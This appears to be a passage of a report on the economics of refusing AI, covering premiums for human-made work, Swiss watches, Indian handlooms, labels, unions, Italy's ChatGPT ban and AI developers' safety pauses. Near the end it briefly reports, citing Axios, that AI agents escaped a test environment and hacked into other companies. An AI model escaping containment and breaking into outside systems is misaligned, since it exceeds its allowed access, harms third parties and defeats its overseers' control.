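A government that cites foreign competition may have other motives. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companies gain from weaker regulation, and politicians may find it more respectable to cite a foreign rival than a company's profits. But the stated reason is plausible, because Milner and Solstad found that policies to promote technology were related to concern about rising international competition.

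Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI, including most software that infers the emotions of employees or pupils. South Korea's broad AI law took effect in January 2026, although the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines. These rules restrict particular uses and leave both economies free to adopt AI almost everywhere else, so they provide little evidence about whether a country could bear the consequences of a general refusal.

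Rivalry can also lead a government to refuse a particular AI system. In early 2025, Australia and Taiwan banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot from government devices because they feared for their data security. Their officials could still use AI from other suppliers.

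## Demand for human-made work: how large a refuge

A firm that refuses AI can charge more than its competitors if customers will pay extra for work because no AI, or no machine, made it. This extra is the human-made premium. It can keep the firm in business only if it covers the added cost of working without AI, enough buyers will pay it, and those buyers can recognize human work or trust a label that identifies it.

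### What the premium has to cover

If translating a brochure costs the translation bureau €1,000, including the translator's pay, the bureau needs a premium of €1,000 minus the price its competitors charge for a translation made with AI.

| Competitors' price | Premium the bureau needs | Premium as a share of competitors' price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €900 | €100 | 11% |
| €700 | €300 | 43% |
| €400 | €600 | 150% |
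| €100 | €900 | 900% |

As AI translations get cheaper, the premium for the bureau's €1,000 human translation grows without limit as a percentage, but it never exceeds €1,000. A client who would pay €1,000 extra for a human translation will stay with the bureau even if AI translations become free. A client who would pay €200 extra leaves once competitors charge less than €800. If clients also like getting their brochure within the hour, the extra amount they would pay for human work has to cover the value of that speed as well as the price difference.

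In fiction, AI may already be near the bottom of the table. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared prose by expert writers with prose by AI models given extra training on books. Readers preferred the AI's prose, which cost about 99.7% less. At that rate, a text for which a writer charges $1,000 would compete with one that costs $3 to generate. A publisher would save less, because someone still has to choose and edit the text.

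Even if the premium for human-made work is high enough to sustain a maker, it protects only as many makers as its buyers can support. Suppose a trade has 1,000 makers with equal incomes. Buyers who account for 10% of spending keep paying the old price for human work, and everyone else switches to AI. About 100 makers keep their income and 900 lose theirs. If 300 makers stay and split the remaining customers equally, each earns a third of what they used to.

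### When slow work grows dearer

The economists William Baumol and William Bowen argued in *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966) that some work becomes more expensive because nobody can speed it up. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did when it was written. As output per hour rises in other industries, employers there can pay more. Musicians could take those jobs, so orchestras have to raise wages too, which benefits musicians with steady work but makes concerts more expensive relative to other things. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

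If wages rise by 2% a year, a concert becomes 64% more expensive over 25 years, but the audience's income also rises by 64%, so people can still afford to go. Suppose attendance grows in proportion to income, and each 1% rise in price reduces it by 0.5%. Attendance then grows by 28%. If each 1% rise in price instead reduces it by 2%, because people have an alternative they like nearly as much, attendance falls by 39%. Musicians who still have work earn 64% more in both cases, but far fewer have work in the second.

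AI can speed up translation, but the bureau chooses not to use it. This puts the bureau closer to the second case, because clients can compare its rising price with a competitor's falling one. Baumol's effect raises a holdout's income when buyers want a person's time, as they do from a live concert or a private tutor. When buyers want only the finished text, the effect mostly drives them away. It also depends on good wages elsewhere, because if AI reduces what musicians could earn in other jobs, orchestras don't need to raise their pay.

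In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas is optimistic about demand for human work in a rich, automated economy. According to a summary of the essay on Mihail Velikov's website, people want some goods partly because others can't have them, and getting richer doesn't satisfy this wish. In an art experiment that Imas ran with Mandel, AI involvement eliminated the premium for exclusivity. The summary also cites economists who found that rising incomes moved spending between industries about three times as strongly as changing prices did. If human-made work is a luxury, its share of spending could therefore grow even as its price rises.

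Imas cites Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Those baristas still use espresso machines, so the example is better evidence of demand for hospitality than of demand for work done without machines. Work valued for its exclusivity can also employ only a limited number of people. If clients want a translation because few others can get one like it, most translators can't be selling it.

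### Swiss watches after quartz

In 1945, Swiss firms had over 80% of the world watch market (Works in Progress, *Watch men*). The first quartz watch appeared in 1969, and quartz watches soon kept better time than mechanical ones and sold at a much lower price. Swiss production fell from 96 million watches in 1974 to 45 million in 1983 (Commoncog, *How Swatch Saved the Swiss Watch Industry From The Quartz Crisis*). Employment in the industry fell from 90,000 to 30,000 between 1970 and 1988 (Swiss government SME portal, *Boom in watchmaking industry employment*, 2023).

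Europa Star, a watch-trade magazine, argues that the rapid rise of the Swiss franc set off the collapse by making Swiss watches expensive abroad. The losses of those years therefore probably overstate the damage that quartz, a better technology, did on its own.

*Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field* (Raffaelli, 2013) studies how demand for mechanical watches returned after 1983, when people thought the technology was dead. Makers could no longer sell their watches on accuracy, so they sold them on craftsmanship, history and status. Jean-Claude Biver, who revived the old brand Blancpain in the early 1980s, advertised that it had never made a quartz watch and never would, which is about as close as an industrial firm has come to making money from refusal itself.

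Swiss watch exports reached a record 26.7 billion francs in 2023, according to Deloitte's *Swiss Watch Industry Study*. In 2024 their value fell by almost 3%, and the number of watches exported fell by 10%, or roughly 1.5 million. Switzerland therefore exports around 15 million watches a year, about a sixth of what it made in 1974, at an average of roughly 1,700 francs each. Mechanical watches make up most of the export value, although quartz watches still outnumber them.

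The recovery came too late for most of the people who had lost their jobs. A watchmaker dismissed at 40 in 1975 would have been 87 in September 2022, when the industry employed 60,823 people, still about a third fewer than in 1970. The number of firms fell from 1,600 in 1970 to 572, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry. Swiss watchmaking as a whole did not refuse quartz. The Swatch, a cheap plastic quartz watch launched in 1983, helped to rescue the industry, so the 60,823 include many people who don't depend on mechanical watches.

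Buyers of mechanical watches pay partly for something others can see and recognise. The translation bureau's clients can't show off a human translation in the same way, because readers of the brochure don't know who translated it.

### Indian handlooms

Handloom weaving in India has survived with far more workers and far less money. The 2019–20 census counted 2.67 million weavers and 0.85 million people in related work, according to NCAER's *Counting Handloom Weavers in India*. That is about eleven times as many weavers as Britain had in 1820. Textile Value Chain's *Number and Per Capita Income of Handloom Weavers* (2020) reports that the number of handloom households rose from 2.78 million to 3.14 million in the ten years before the census, although NCAER warns that weavers are hard to count.

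Official estimates for the mid-2010s put the output of India's hand weavers at over seven billion square metres a year, about 15% of the country's cloth. Exports earned roughly $350 million a year, only about $100 for each worker in the later census, so the weavers depend mostly on Indian buyers, many of whom want saris. A sari's border often needs different yarn and patterns from its body, and each region has its own designs. Power looms save most on long runs of plain cloth, so they took longer to displace hand weavers from sari making.

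Low pay has kept handwoven cloth affordable. In India's 2019–20 handloom census, 67.1% of weaver households earned less than 5,000 rupees a month, then about $70. Ten years earlier the share was 99%, but much of the apparent improvement is inflation, since consumer prices roughly doubled in between. Handloom workers averaged 168 working days a year, according to IIM Shillong (2021). India's Ministry of Textiles told parliament that the Minimum Wages Act doesn't apply to handloom weaving because it is mainly an individual household activity.

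The state helps maintain demand. A 1985 law reserves certain textiles for handlooms, including many kinds of sari, though power-loom owners have often ignored it. The Press Information Bureau (2026) also lists awards, market access and authenticity safeguards among the government's measures. It adds that over 72% of the workers are women. Many of them weave at home and have few other ways to earn money, so most are probably not refusing the power loom, just as Britain's handloom weavers were not.

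The bureau's translators could try to survive in the same way. If competitors charge €400 for a brochure and no client will pay more, the bureau can match that price only by cutting its translators' pay. In a city with high rents, they would probably find other jobs long before their incomes fell as far as a weaver's.

### What people pay when AI is the alternative

Most people say they value human work more. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), a survey about creative work, 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for work made by a human. But the respondents had no money at stake, and people act differently when they do.

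In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story written by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Half of them believed that the author Jason Brown had written it, and the other half knew that it came from AI. Those who knew rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower. The researchers then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each person would give up to read the ending. They used a random price so that the answers had real financial consequences, as in the social media experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues.

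The average offer was about 18 cents, and the two groups differed by only 0.2 cents. In a later question, 36.6% of participants said they would have paid more for a human's writing, but even among them the label had no significant effect on offers. Abel and Johnson found no difference in the spread of offers between the two groups, so there was little sign of a small group willing to pay much more. The design may hide some of the premium, though, because people midway through a story may care more about how it ends than about who wrote it, and nobody could offer more than 50 cents.

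In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) created a small computer-game market with 1,025 participants. Some people designed games with the help of an AI coding agent, while an AI designed other games by itself. In the first study, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents to play an AI's game instead of a basic one, and 37 cents to play a person's. Games by professionals, such as game developers and graphic designers, did better than those by amateurs but earned less than the AI's.

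Telling buyers whether a person or an AI had designed a game made no significant difference. They offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. Telling them that their money would go to the human designer didn't help either. But the human designers also used AI to write their code, so the experiment tested a preference for human ideas rather than for work made without AI. The designers also overestimated their own appeal, and holdouts might do the same. Amateurs had expected their games to earn 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had expected 17 cents more.

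Music provides better evidence of a premium. In *When Music is Made by AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) played human and AI songs to 1,248 German-speaking listeners. Those who didn't know which was which slightly preferred the AI songs and were willing to pay the same for both kinds. Disclosing that a song came from AI made people less willing to pay for it. In *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, the researchers explain that this effect came mainly from pop listeners. In an earlier experiment with electronic dance music, an AI label didn't lower people's ratings. Fans of a pop singer may care more about the person behind the song than clubgoers do.

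Listeners may also be less willing to support AI music in public than to enjoy it alone. In the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026), 88% of people preferred human-made music in the abstract. Within a minute of listening, they rated a song labelled as AI just as highly as the same song with a human label. But they remained 15% to 25% less willing to endorse AI music, for instance by sharing it. Abel and Johnson's readers made their offers privately, so they could not impress anyone by supporting a human author.

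These experiments involve small sums and products that last a few minutes, so they can't rule out a larger premium for a wedding song or a favourite novelist. But they make it hard to believe that 72.9% of buyers would pay a premium. In the marketplace study that Stanford GSB described, labels didn't put off real buyers of stock images either. A bureau that needs an extra €600 for each brochure would have to find unusually committed clients.

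### Labels and platforms without AI

In early 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books, as Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025) reported. A year later it opened the scheme to authors who weren't members. They pay $10 a title, pass an identity check and can certify ten titles a year without special permission, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026). Readers can look up each book in a public database.

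An author can use AI and still qualify for the Authors Guild's mark. She attests that the book contains no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated text, but the Guild lets her use AI for research, brainstorming and outlining. A novelist who never uses a chatbot therefore gets the same mark as one who plotted the whole book with one. The scheme relies mainly on the author's word, because the identity check doesn't verify how she wrote the book.

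AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, reports that about 3,000 members certified 5,000 titles during the trial period, and that Britain's Society of Authors launched a similar logo in March 2026. Those 5,000 titles are few compared with the more than two million that Americans publish each year, most of them self-published. The count also measures authors' interest in the mark rather than readers' interest, which the premium depends on. There is no good evidence yet that a certified book sells more copies or at a higher price.

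In January 2026, the music site Bandcamp banned music that AI generated "wholly or in substantial part", according to CMS's *AI-Generated Music* (2026). The site asks users to report suspicious tracks and reserves the right to remove music on suspicion alone, according to Bess's *Bandcamp bans AI music from the platform*. Musicians who refuse AI can benefit from the ban even if no listener pays more for human-made work, because they no longer compete with AI for that site's customers.

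How much musicians benefit from Bandcamp's ban depends on how many customers the site keeps. Before the ban, one Bandcamp Friday, when the company gives up its share of sales, raised $3.2 million for independent artists (Townsend, 2026, *Bandcamp bans AI-generated music*). This shows that people spend money on the site, but not whether the ban attracted any of them. By comparison, streaming brought in $20.4 billion in recorded-music revenue worldwide in 2024.

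Streaming services divide much of their revenue by share of streams. If AI tracks get 20% of the streams on a service with a fixed pool of royalties, human musicians receive 20% less, even if no listener deliberately chose AI music. BusinessWorld reports that Deezer tags AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, but hasn't changed how it pays for them. Tidal decided to stop paying royalties for tracks made wholly by AI, according to 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won't Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music*. The rule applies only if AI made every component of a song, so a producer might avoid it by adding one recorded guitar part.

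### False labels

A premium for human-made work gives sellers a reason to lie. If a human translation sells for €1,000 and an AI translation costs €400 to make, a bureau that sells the AI translation as human gains €600. If it has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed €12,000 per false translation for honesty to pay better.

Honest holdouts then lose money because others label their work falsely. Suppose competitors charge €400 for a translation, and a client would pay €600 more for one she knew was human. If she thinks 30% of the labels are false, the label is worth only €420 to her. She will then pay at most €820, rather than the €1,000 she would pay if she trusted the label, so an honest bureau with costs of €1,000 can't cover them.

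Buyers can rarely check for themselves whether a person made a work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made 50 pictures. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. People called their favourite picture human 76.6% of the time, while other participants called the same pictures human 54.6% of the time. Even among those who disliked AI art most, at least a third picked an AI picture as their favourite and believed a person had made it. Someone who wants human art could therefore spend her whole budget on AI art and be pleased with it, believing that people made it.

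Deezer and the polling company Ipsos played 9,000 people three songs, two of them made by AI, and 98% failed to tell them apart, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers are struggling to recognize AI in music*. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. If passing required that, people did worse than chance, presumably because the AI songs sounded human. In the same survey, 80% wanted AI music clearly labeled. The AI band The Velvet Sundown had a million monthly listeners on Spotify before anyone exposed it as AI.

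Software can detect some AI work, but its mistakes hurt holdouts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new tracks come from AI, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the human ones. It would flag 90 AI tracks and 18 human ones. If a platform removed every flagged track, one in six removals would be a mistake, and a musician who had refused AI would have to prove it with drafts or session recordings.

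Holdouts can avoid much of this difficulty by working where buyers can watch them, as pianists and court interpreters do, or for buyers who already know them. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that familiarity between makers and buyers might create a preference for human work that a label doesn't. A client who has worked with the same translator for ten years probably doesn't need a certificate, but a translation bureau can't quickly win new clients this way, and it will need them when the old ones retire.

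## Refusing together: bans, unions and agreements

A translation bureau that can't find enough clients willing to pay extra for human work might try to persuade its competitors to refuse AI too. If none of them uses AI, none of them has lower costs, and the bureau loses nothing by refusing. A collective refusal binds many competitors at once through law, contract, union or professional rule, but each of them could earn more by breaking it.

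### The refusal game

Suppose two bureaus share a city's market. Each earns 10 if both refuse AI. If only one adopts it, the adopter earns 14 and the holdout 4. If both adopt it, competition forces them to pass most of the savings on to clients, and each earns 7. The table shows one bureau's earnings.

| | Competitor refuses | Competitor adopts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bureau refuses | 10 | 4 |
| Bureau adopts | 14 | 7 |

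The bureau earns more by adopting AI whether its competitor refuses AI (14 instead of 10) or adopts it (7 instead of 4). The competitor can make the same calculation, so both adopt AI and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had refused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Davidson applied to the leading AI developers.

A penalty can change the result. If the translators' association fines adopters 5, a bureau that adopts earns 9 when its competitor refuses and 2 when its competitor also adopts. Refusing is then better in both cases, as it is with any penalty above 4. With a penalty of 3.5, one bureau would still adopt, earning 10.5 after the fine. Its competitor would keep refusing, because it would earn 4 by refusing and 3.5 by adopting too.

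As with false labels, the penalty must be larger when detection is less likely. If the chance of detection is 10%, the fine must exceed 40, four times what an honest bureau earns.

Two bureaus that expect to compete for many years might keep an agreement to refuse AI without the threat of a fine. Suppose each refuses AI for as long as the other does, and adopts it for good once the other has. A bureau that breaks the agreement gains 4 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year, so by the third year it is worse off. This works only if each bureau can see whether the other is using AI. It also works badly among 200 bureaus, because one cheat does little harm to any of the others and none of them would abandon the agreement just to punish it.

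The game leaves out competitors the rule doesn't cover. If a bureau abroad uses AI and sells to the same clients, the two local bureaus might each earn 4, as a lone holdout does, instead of the 7 they would each earn if they could adopt AI too. The rule would then reduce each local bureau's earnings by 3, although it raised them by 3 when it covered everyone.

It also assumes that each bureau knows whether the other uses AI. A bureau that thinks there is a 50% chance its competitor is cheating can expect to earn 7 on average by obeying the rule, no more than it would earn without the rule. It then has little reason to defend the rule, even if it has never broken it.

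The game includes only the bureaus' earnings, but their clients pay more when both refuse. For this reason, competition law often forbids rival companies to agree not to use a better technique. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. A private pact between translation bureaus to refuse AI could break the same rules. A law or a union contract is safer, since most rich countries exempt collective bargaining by employees from competition law.

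### The ribbon loom

Guilds were associations that decided who could practise a craft in a town, so they could threaten rule-breakers with the loss of their livelihood. Ogilvie notes in *The Economics of Guilds* that they were most common in manufacturing. In the seventeenth century, many ribbon weavers' guilds opposed a new loom that let one person weave up to sixteen silk ribbons at once.

The Dutch authorities tightly restricted the use of this loom and banned its export. According to Burghartz's *Aufbruch in den Kapitalismus 1670–1810*, Emanuel Hoffmann smuggled one out of Haarlem and brought it home to the Swiss city of Basel in 1667, after a long stay with relatives in Amsterdam. He persuaded the city council to allow it, and by 1670 Basel had 22 in use.

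Basel's ribbon weavers complained to the council that year. They feared competition from merchants with more capital, and they feared that the Holy Roman Empire would ban Basel's ribbons as inferior. The council sided with the merchants, who had offered to pay a new export tax on the looms' output. The weavers had relied on the council to enforce their refusal, but the council stood to gain tax revenue by ending it.

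During the 1680s, Basel became the leading supplier of silk ribbons in the Empire. In 1685 the emperor banned the sale of goods made on the new looms, and in 1719 the braid makers of Augsburg had the ban renewed. A ban on sales can affect producers who are beyond the reach of a ban on production. Basel's merchants warned that thousands of people would starve, but the city negotiated a fairly cheap settlement in Frankfurt that kept its access to the trade fair there. A similar ban on foreign AI translations would be even harder to enforce, because they arrive by email and look like any other translation.

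Karl Marx's *Capital* (1867) lists further bans, including Cologne's in 1676, and dates Saxony's open acceptance of the loom to 1765. Some towns therefore kept the loom out for generations, but their weavers still had to compete with Basel's ribbons wherever the imperial ban was weak.

The loom was only one reason for Basel's success. Its merchants had capital and trading contacts across Europe, and France was making it harder for them to resell Parisian fashion goods, which gave them a reason to produce their own. They could also hire cheap labour outside the city. According to the Historisches Museum Basel, having cottage weavers in the countryside operate the looms gave the city its advantage over French competitors.

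Historians disagree about how much guilds held back technology. *Between Innovation and Resistance* (2024), a comparison of Italian ribbon-making towns, reports that some scholars think guilds encouraged invention by securing inventors' profits, while others think they stifled it. Ulrich Pfister's chapter on the ribbon loom in *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (edited by Epstein and Prak, 2008) adds that guilds trained the skilled people a new machine needed, even when their members resisted the machine.

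Basel's silk dyers had more success than its ribbon weavers. Under rules of 1655, a merchant without guild training couldn't employ journeymen or apprentices to dye silk. The ribbon manufacturers complained that local dyers couldn't produce fashionable colours such as a deep red called ponceau, and sent yarn to Zurich, Bern, Italy and Holland instead. The council let some manufacturers dye certain colours, but in 1745 it forbade them to dye at all.

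This ban held. The dyers adapted better to what the manufacturers wanted, the council let each master employ more people, and the manufacturers gained a say in prices. Burghartz knows of no further complaints from the second half of the century. The dyers were resisting a new way of organising their trade rather than a machine, so the comparison with AI is loose. But the case suggests that a collective refusal lasts longer when customers get enough of what they want to stop trying to avoid it.

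### The New York typographers

New York's typographers had a strong position because a daily newspaper can't move abroad as easily as ribbon weaving can. Their union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, was known as Big Six. Its members set text on Linotype machines, which cast each line of type in hot metal. Computers threatened to make most of this work unnecessary.

The typographers joined a 114-day newspaper strike in 1962–63. In the negotiations that followed, the papers bargained away their right to new forms of automation in 1965, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*. Under another of the union's protections, members could be paid to reset text that an advertiser had already supplied as ready-to-print type, and the paper threw their version away.

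When the New York Post wanted a typesetting computer, the union demanded half of the wage savings. The publisher, Dorothy Schiff, gave up the computer, as Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reported. The demand worked like the penalty in the refusal game. If a computer saved $100,000 a year in wages and cost $60,000 to run, the paper would gain $40,000 by using it. After paying the union half of the savings, $50,000, it would lose $10,000.

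Journalists worried that this strategy might close more papers. They thought a typographer could find a job in a print shop more easily than a reporter could find one at another newspaper. Four of New York's seven major dailies had disappeared by 1967. The strikes probably contributed, but the papers were also losing readers and advertisers to television and the suburbs, where the union's contracts didn't apply.

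Not all unions fought automation this hard. Parker (2022), in *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation*, contrasts the typographers with industrial unions whose members had many occupations. The industrial unions cautiously accepted automation, partly because they expected it to help the wider economy and improve the work of those who kept their jobs. Few members of a typographers' union could benefit in this way. By the same reasoning, an association of translators would probably resist AI harder than a union covering everyone in publishing.

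In September 1973, Bertram Powers, leader of the typographers' union Big Six, attended a trade show disguised as an apprentice to see the latest typesetting equipment. According to History of Information, a salesman told him the equipment was good enough to make unionised printers irrelevant. Powers' members struck at the Daily News the following May, and the paper printed two million copies a day without them. A printer interviewed for History Matters recalled that members of other unions crossed the picket line and that some did the typographers' work.

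The union's threat to stop the presses had lost most of its force, but Powers still obtained a contract that guaranteed the printers work for life, even after it ended. In return, the Times and the Daily News could automate their typesetting as they liked for eleven years. Members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *New York Goes Modern*.

The guarantee was less expensive for the papers than it sounds. If a newspaper promises lifelong work to 800 printers and 40 of them retire each year, it is still paying 400 after ten years and none after twenty, while its savings on typesetting continue indefinitely. The Washington Post, which had about 1,000 printers, signed a similar guarantee the same year, according to APWU (2003).

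The printers gave in, but on terms that protected their incomes. A 45-year-old typesetter could expect to keep working until retirement, but the terms offered nothing to teenagers who had hoped to learn the trade. Brewminate reports that their union, the International Typographical Union, lost half its membership between 1984 and 1987 and merged with the Communications Workers of America in 1986.

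### The Writers Guild of America

Hollywood's screenwriters sought a narrower refusal. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and 99% of voting members approved the resulting contract, according to Michigan Public (2023). The contract also set minimum staff numbers for writers' rooms, Carpenter reports in *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers' new WGA contract*.

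Under the contract, a studio can't require a writer to use AI. A writer may use it if the studio agrees. The studio has to tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material, and it can't treat AI as the author of a script or use AI text to reduce a writer's credit. The contract leaves studios free to use AI for other work, such as planning a budget.

A writer who refuses AI therefore has a right that doesn't depend on her employer, unlike an employee whose company has withdrawn an AI mandate. She still competes with writers who choose to use AI, and a studio may prefer them if they deliver sooner. But those writers can't charge less than the minimum fees the Guild also sets. If the minimum for a script is $100,000, a writer who finishes it in half the time with AI still has to charge at least $100,000. Britain's handloom weavers wanted a legal minimum wage for much the same reason, but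 Parliament rejected the bill.

The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* states that the new contract preserves everything the union won on AI in 2023. The contract also requires a studio to notify the Guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system that generates material. The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers.

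This addition gives writers information and a meeting, but no veto and no guaranteed share of the money. The Guild had other priorities, including its health fund, which was running short because medical costs had risen and a shrinking industry employed fewer writers. The union secured at least $321 million for the fund, and most minimum fees rise by only 1.5% in the first year. The contract runs until May 2030, and 90.38% of voting members approved it, according to the Writers Guild of America's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026).

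The refusal has probably lasted partly because the studios give up so little by it. They can still use AI in most of their business, and in 2023 few of them would have trusted it to write a film. Keeping the same terms in 2030 could be harder if AI scripts are much better by then. The contract also doesn't cover producers who never signed it, so an independent company or an online video channel can publish AI-written drama without asking the Guild. If audiences move to these producers, Guild members could have less work even if they keep every protection.

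### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for the way OpenAI collected personal data to train its models. The authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. The sudden ban let researchers observe what happens when one country loses access to a tool its neighbours keep, although Italy hadn't decided to refuse AI in general.

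Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used GitHub records to compare programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France. Among programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Other measures of their work didn't change significantly.

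A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced this result in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covered more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and used broader measures of output. The researchers found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output, though Italians resolved fewer reported bugs and tasks, known as issues.

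Less experienced programmers did better during the ban. In its first two working days, they were about 10% more likely to record any output, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions at the time, and beginners may have had trouble noticing the errors. The researchers can't rule out that ChatGPT had simply been distracting them.

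The study therefore provides little support for the idea that Italian programmers suffered badly from the ban, and even less evidence about how much harm a ban would do in late 2026. Italians could still use the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and today's systems write much better code than ChatGPT did in 2023. The researchers also compared only four working days before the ban with four after it, so they could not have detected a growth gap that builds up over years.

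Many Italians looked for ways round the ban, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. On Google's 100-point scale of search interest, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points above the expected level on the first working day and about 21 points above it over the week. Use of bridges, which are hard-to-block entry points to the anonymous network Tor, rose by about 9%. These figures don't show how many people reached ChatGPT. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers, so people probably used them mostly at home.

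The ban did more harm to financial analysts, who predict companies' earnings. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts covering the same companies. During the ban, the Italians used less AI and issued fewer forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate. Like the bureau abroad, the foreign analysts served the same market but weren't subject to the ban.

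Investors seem to have expected the ban to hurt some companies as well. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an earlier working paper by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), found that shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed companies. Share prices reflect investors' fears as well as companies' actual losses, and the ban was too short to show whether those fears were justified.

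### Schools, companies and hidden use

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023, citing concerns about cheating and accuracy. In May, the schools chancellor, David Banks, dropped the policy. He wrote that initial fear had led the schools to overlook how AI could help pupils and teachers, and that pupils would need to understand it in their working lives. Pupils could easily avoid the block by using ChatGPT on a phone or at home.

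Some large companies also changed course. JPMorgan Chase restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT in February 2023, then gave tens of thousands of them an in-house assistant based on OpenAI's models in 2024. Samsung banned generative AI on company devices in May 2023, after engineers uploaded confidential code to ChatGPT. That November it presented its own AI model, which its staff were already using.

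These organisations mostly objected to particular risks, such as leaked data, and changed their rules once they thought they could manage those risks. So their reversals are weak evidence about people who object to AI itself. A bank that worries about its clients' data can buy a more secure system, but no such fix would resolve the objection of a bureau owner who thinks translation should be human work.

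A ban can also remain in force while people ignore it. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 57% said they had hidden it and presented AI-generated work as their own. Many of these employees probably had no rule against using AI, so the figure doesn't measure how often people break bans. The survey is also from the winter of 2024–25, and more people use AI at work now.

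Employers who ban AI have trouble checking whether staff comply, because a translator, for example, can run a page through a chatbot on her own phone. A translation bureau could ask its translators to work in the office on monitored computers, but this would cost money and might drive away people who joined for the craft. It could instead rely on colleagues who share the owner's convictions and would disapprove of cheating, which is easier when the staff is small.

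### AI developers' own restraint

The companies that develop AI face a version of the refusal game when they consider slowing down. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers, researchers and influence to those that continue. Until 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had promised to pause development anyway if the necessary safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this promise was part of a policy that set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require.

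The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the unconditional commitment to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy instead commits Anthropic to publish safety plans and risk reports, with some external review, and separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

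Anthropic told Business Insider that it was no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. It argued in the policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. On this view, pausing alone puts the developer at a great disadvantage and may not even reduce the danger.

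Many critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and asks why any other company should make a commitment if Anthropic can't keep one. The promise to pause could have mattered most when competition was fierce, because a developer with no close rivals gives up little by pausing. Anthropic therefore withdrew it when outsiders most needed it. But the critics' argument doesn't show that keeping the promise would have slowed anyone else.

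In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate pause. The signers include senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

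According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the letter's signers cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI's advance, and that the company hopes to contribute to work led by the American government.

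Companies that ask for a rule binding everyone may be sincere, since the refusal game gives them a good reason to want one. But while no rule exists, asking for one requires little of them and lets them continue. A developer can sometimes stop alone. Axios reports that OpenAI paused training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. But a short pause to repair its own safeguards harms a developer much less than falling behind for a year.

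Opponents of a slowdown cite its economic cost and competition from China. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown could reduce many people's savings. American companies and officials fear that Chinese developers would take the lead. Some of China's most capable models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them, and an agreement would do little to control copies that people already have.

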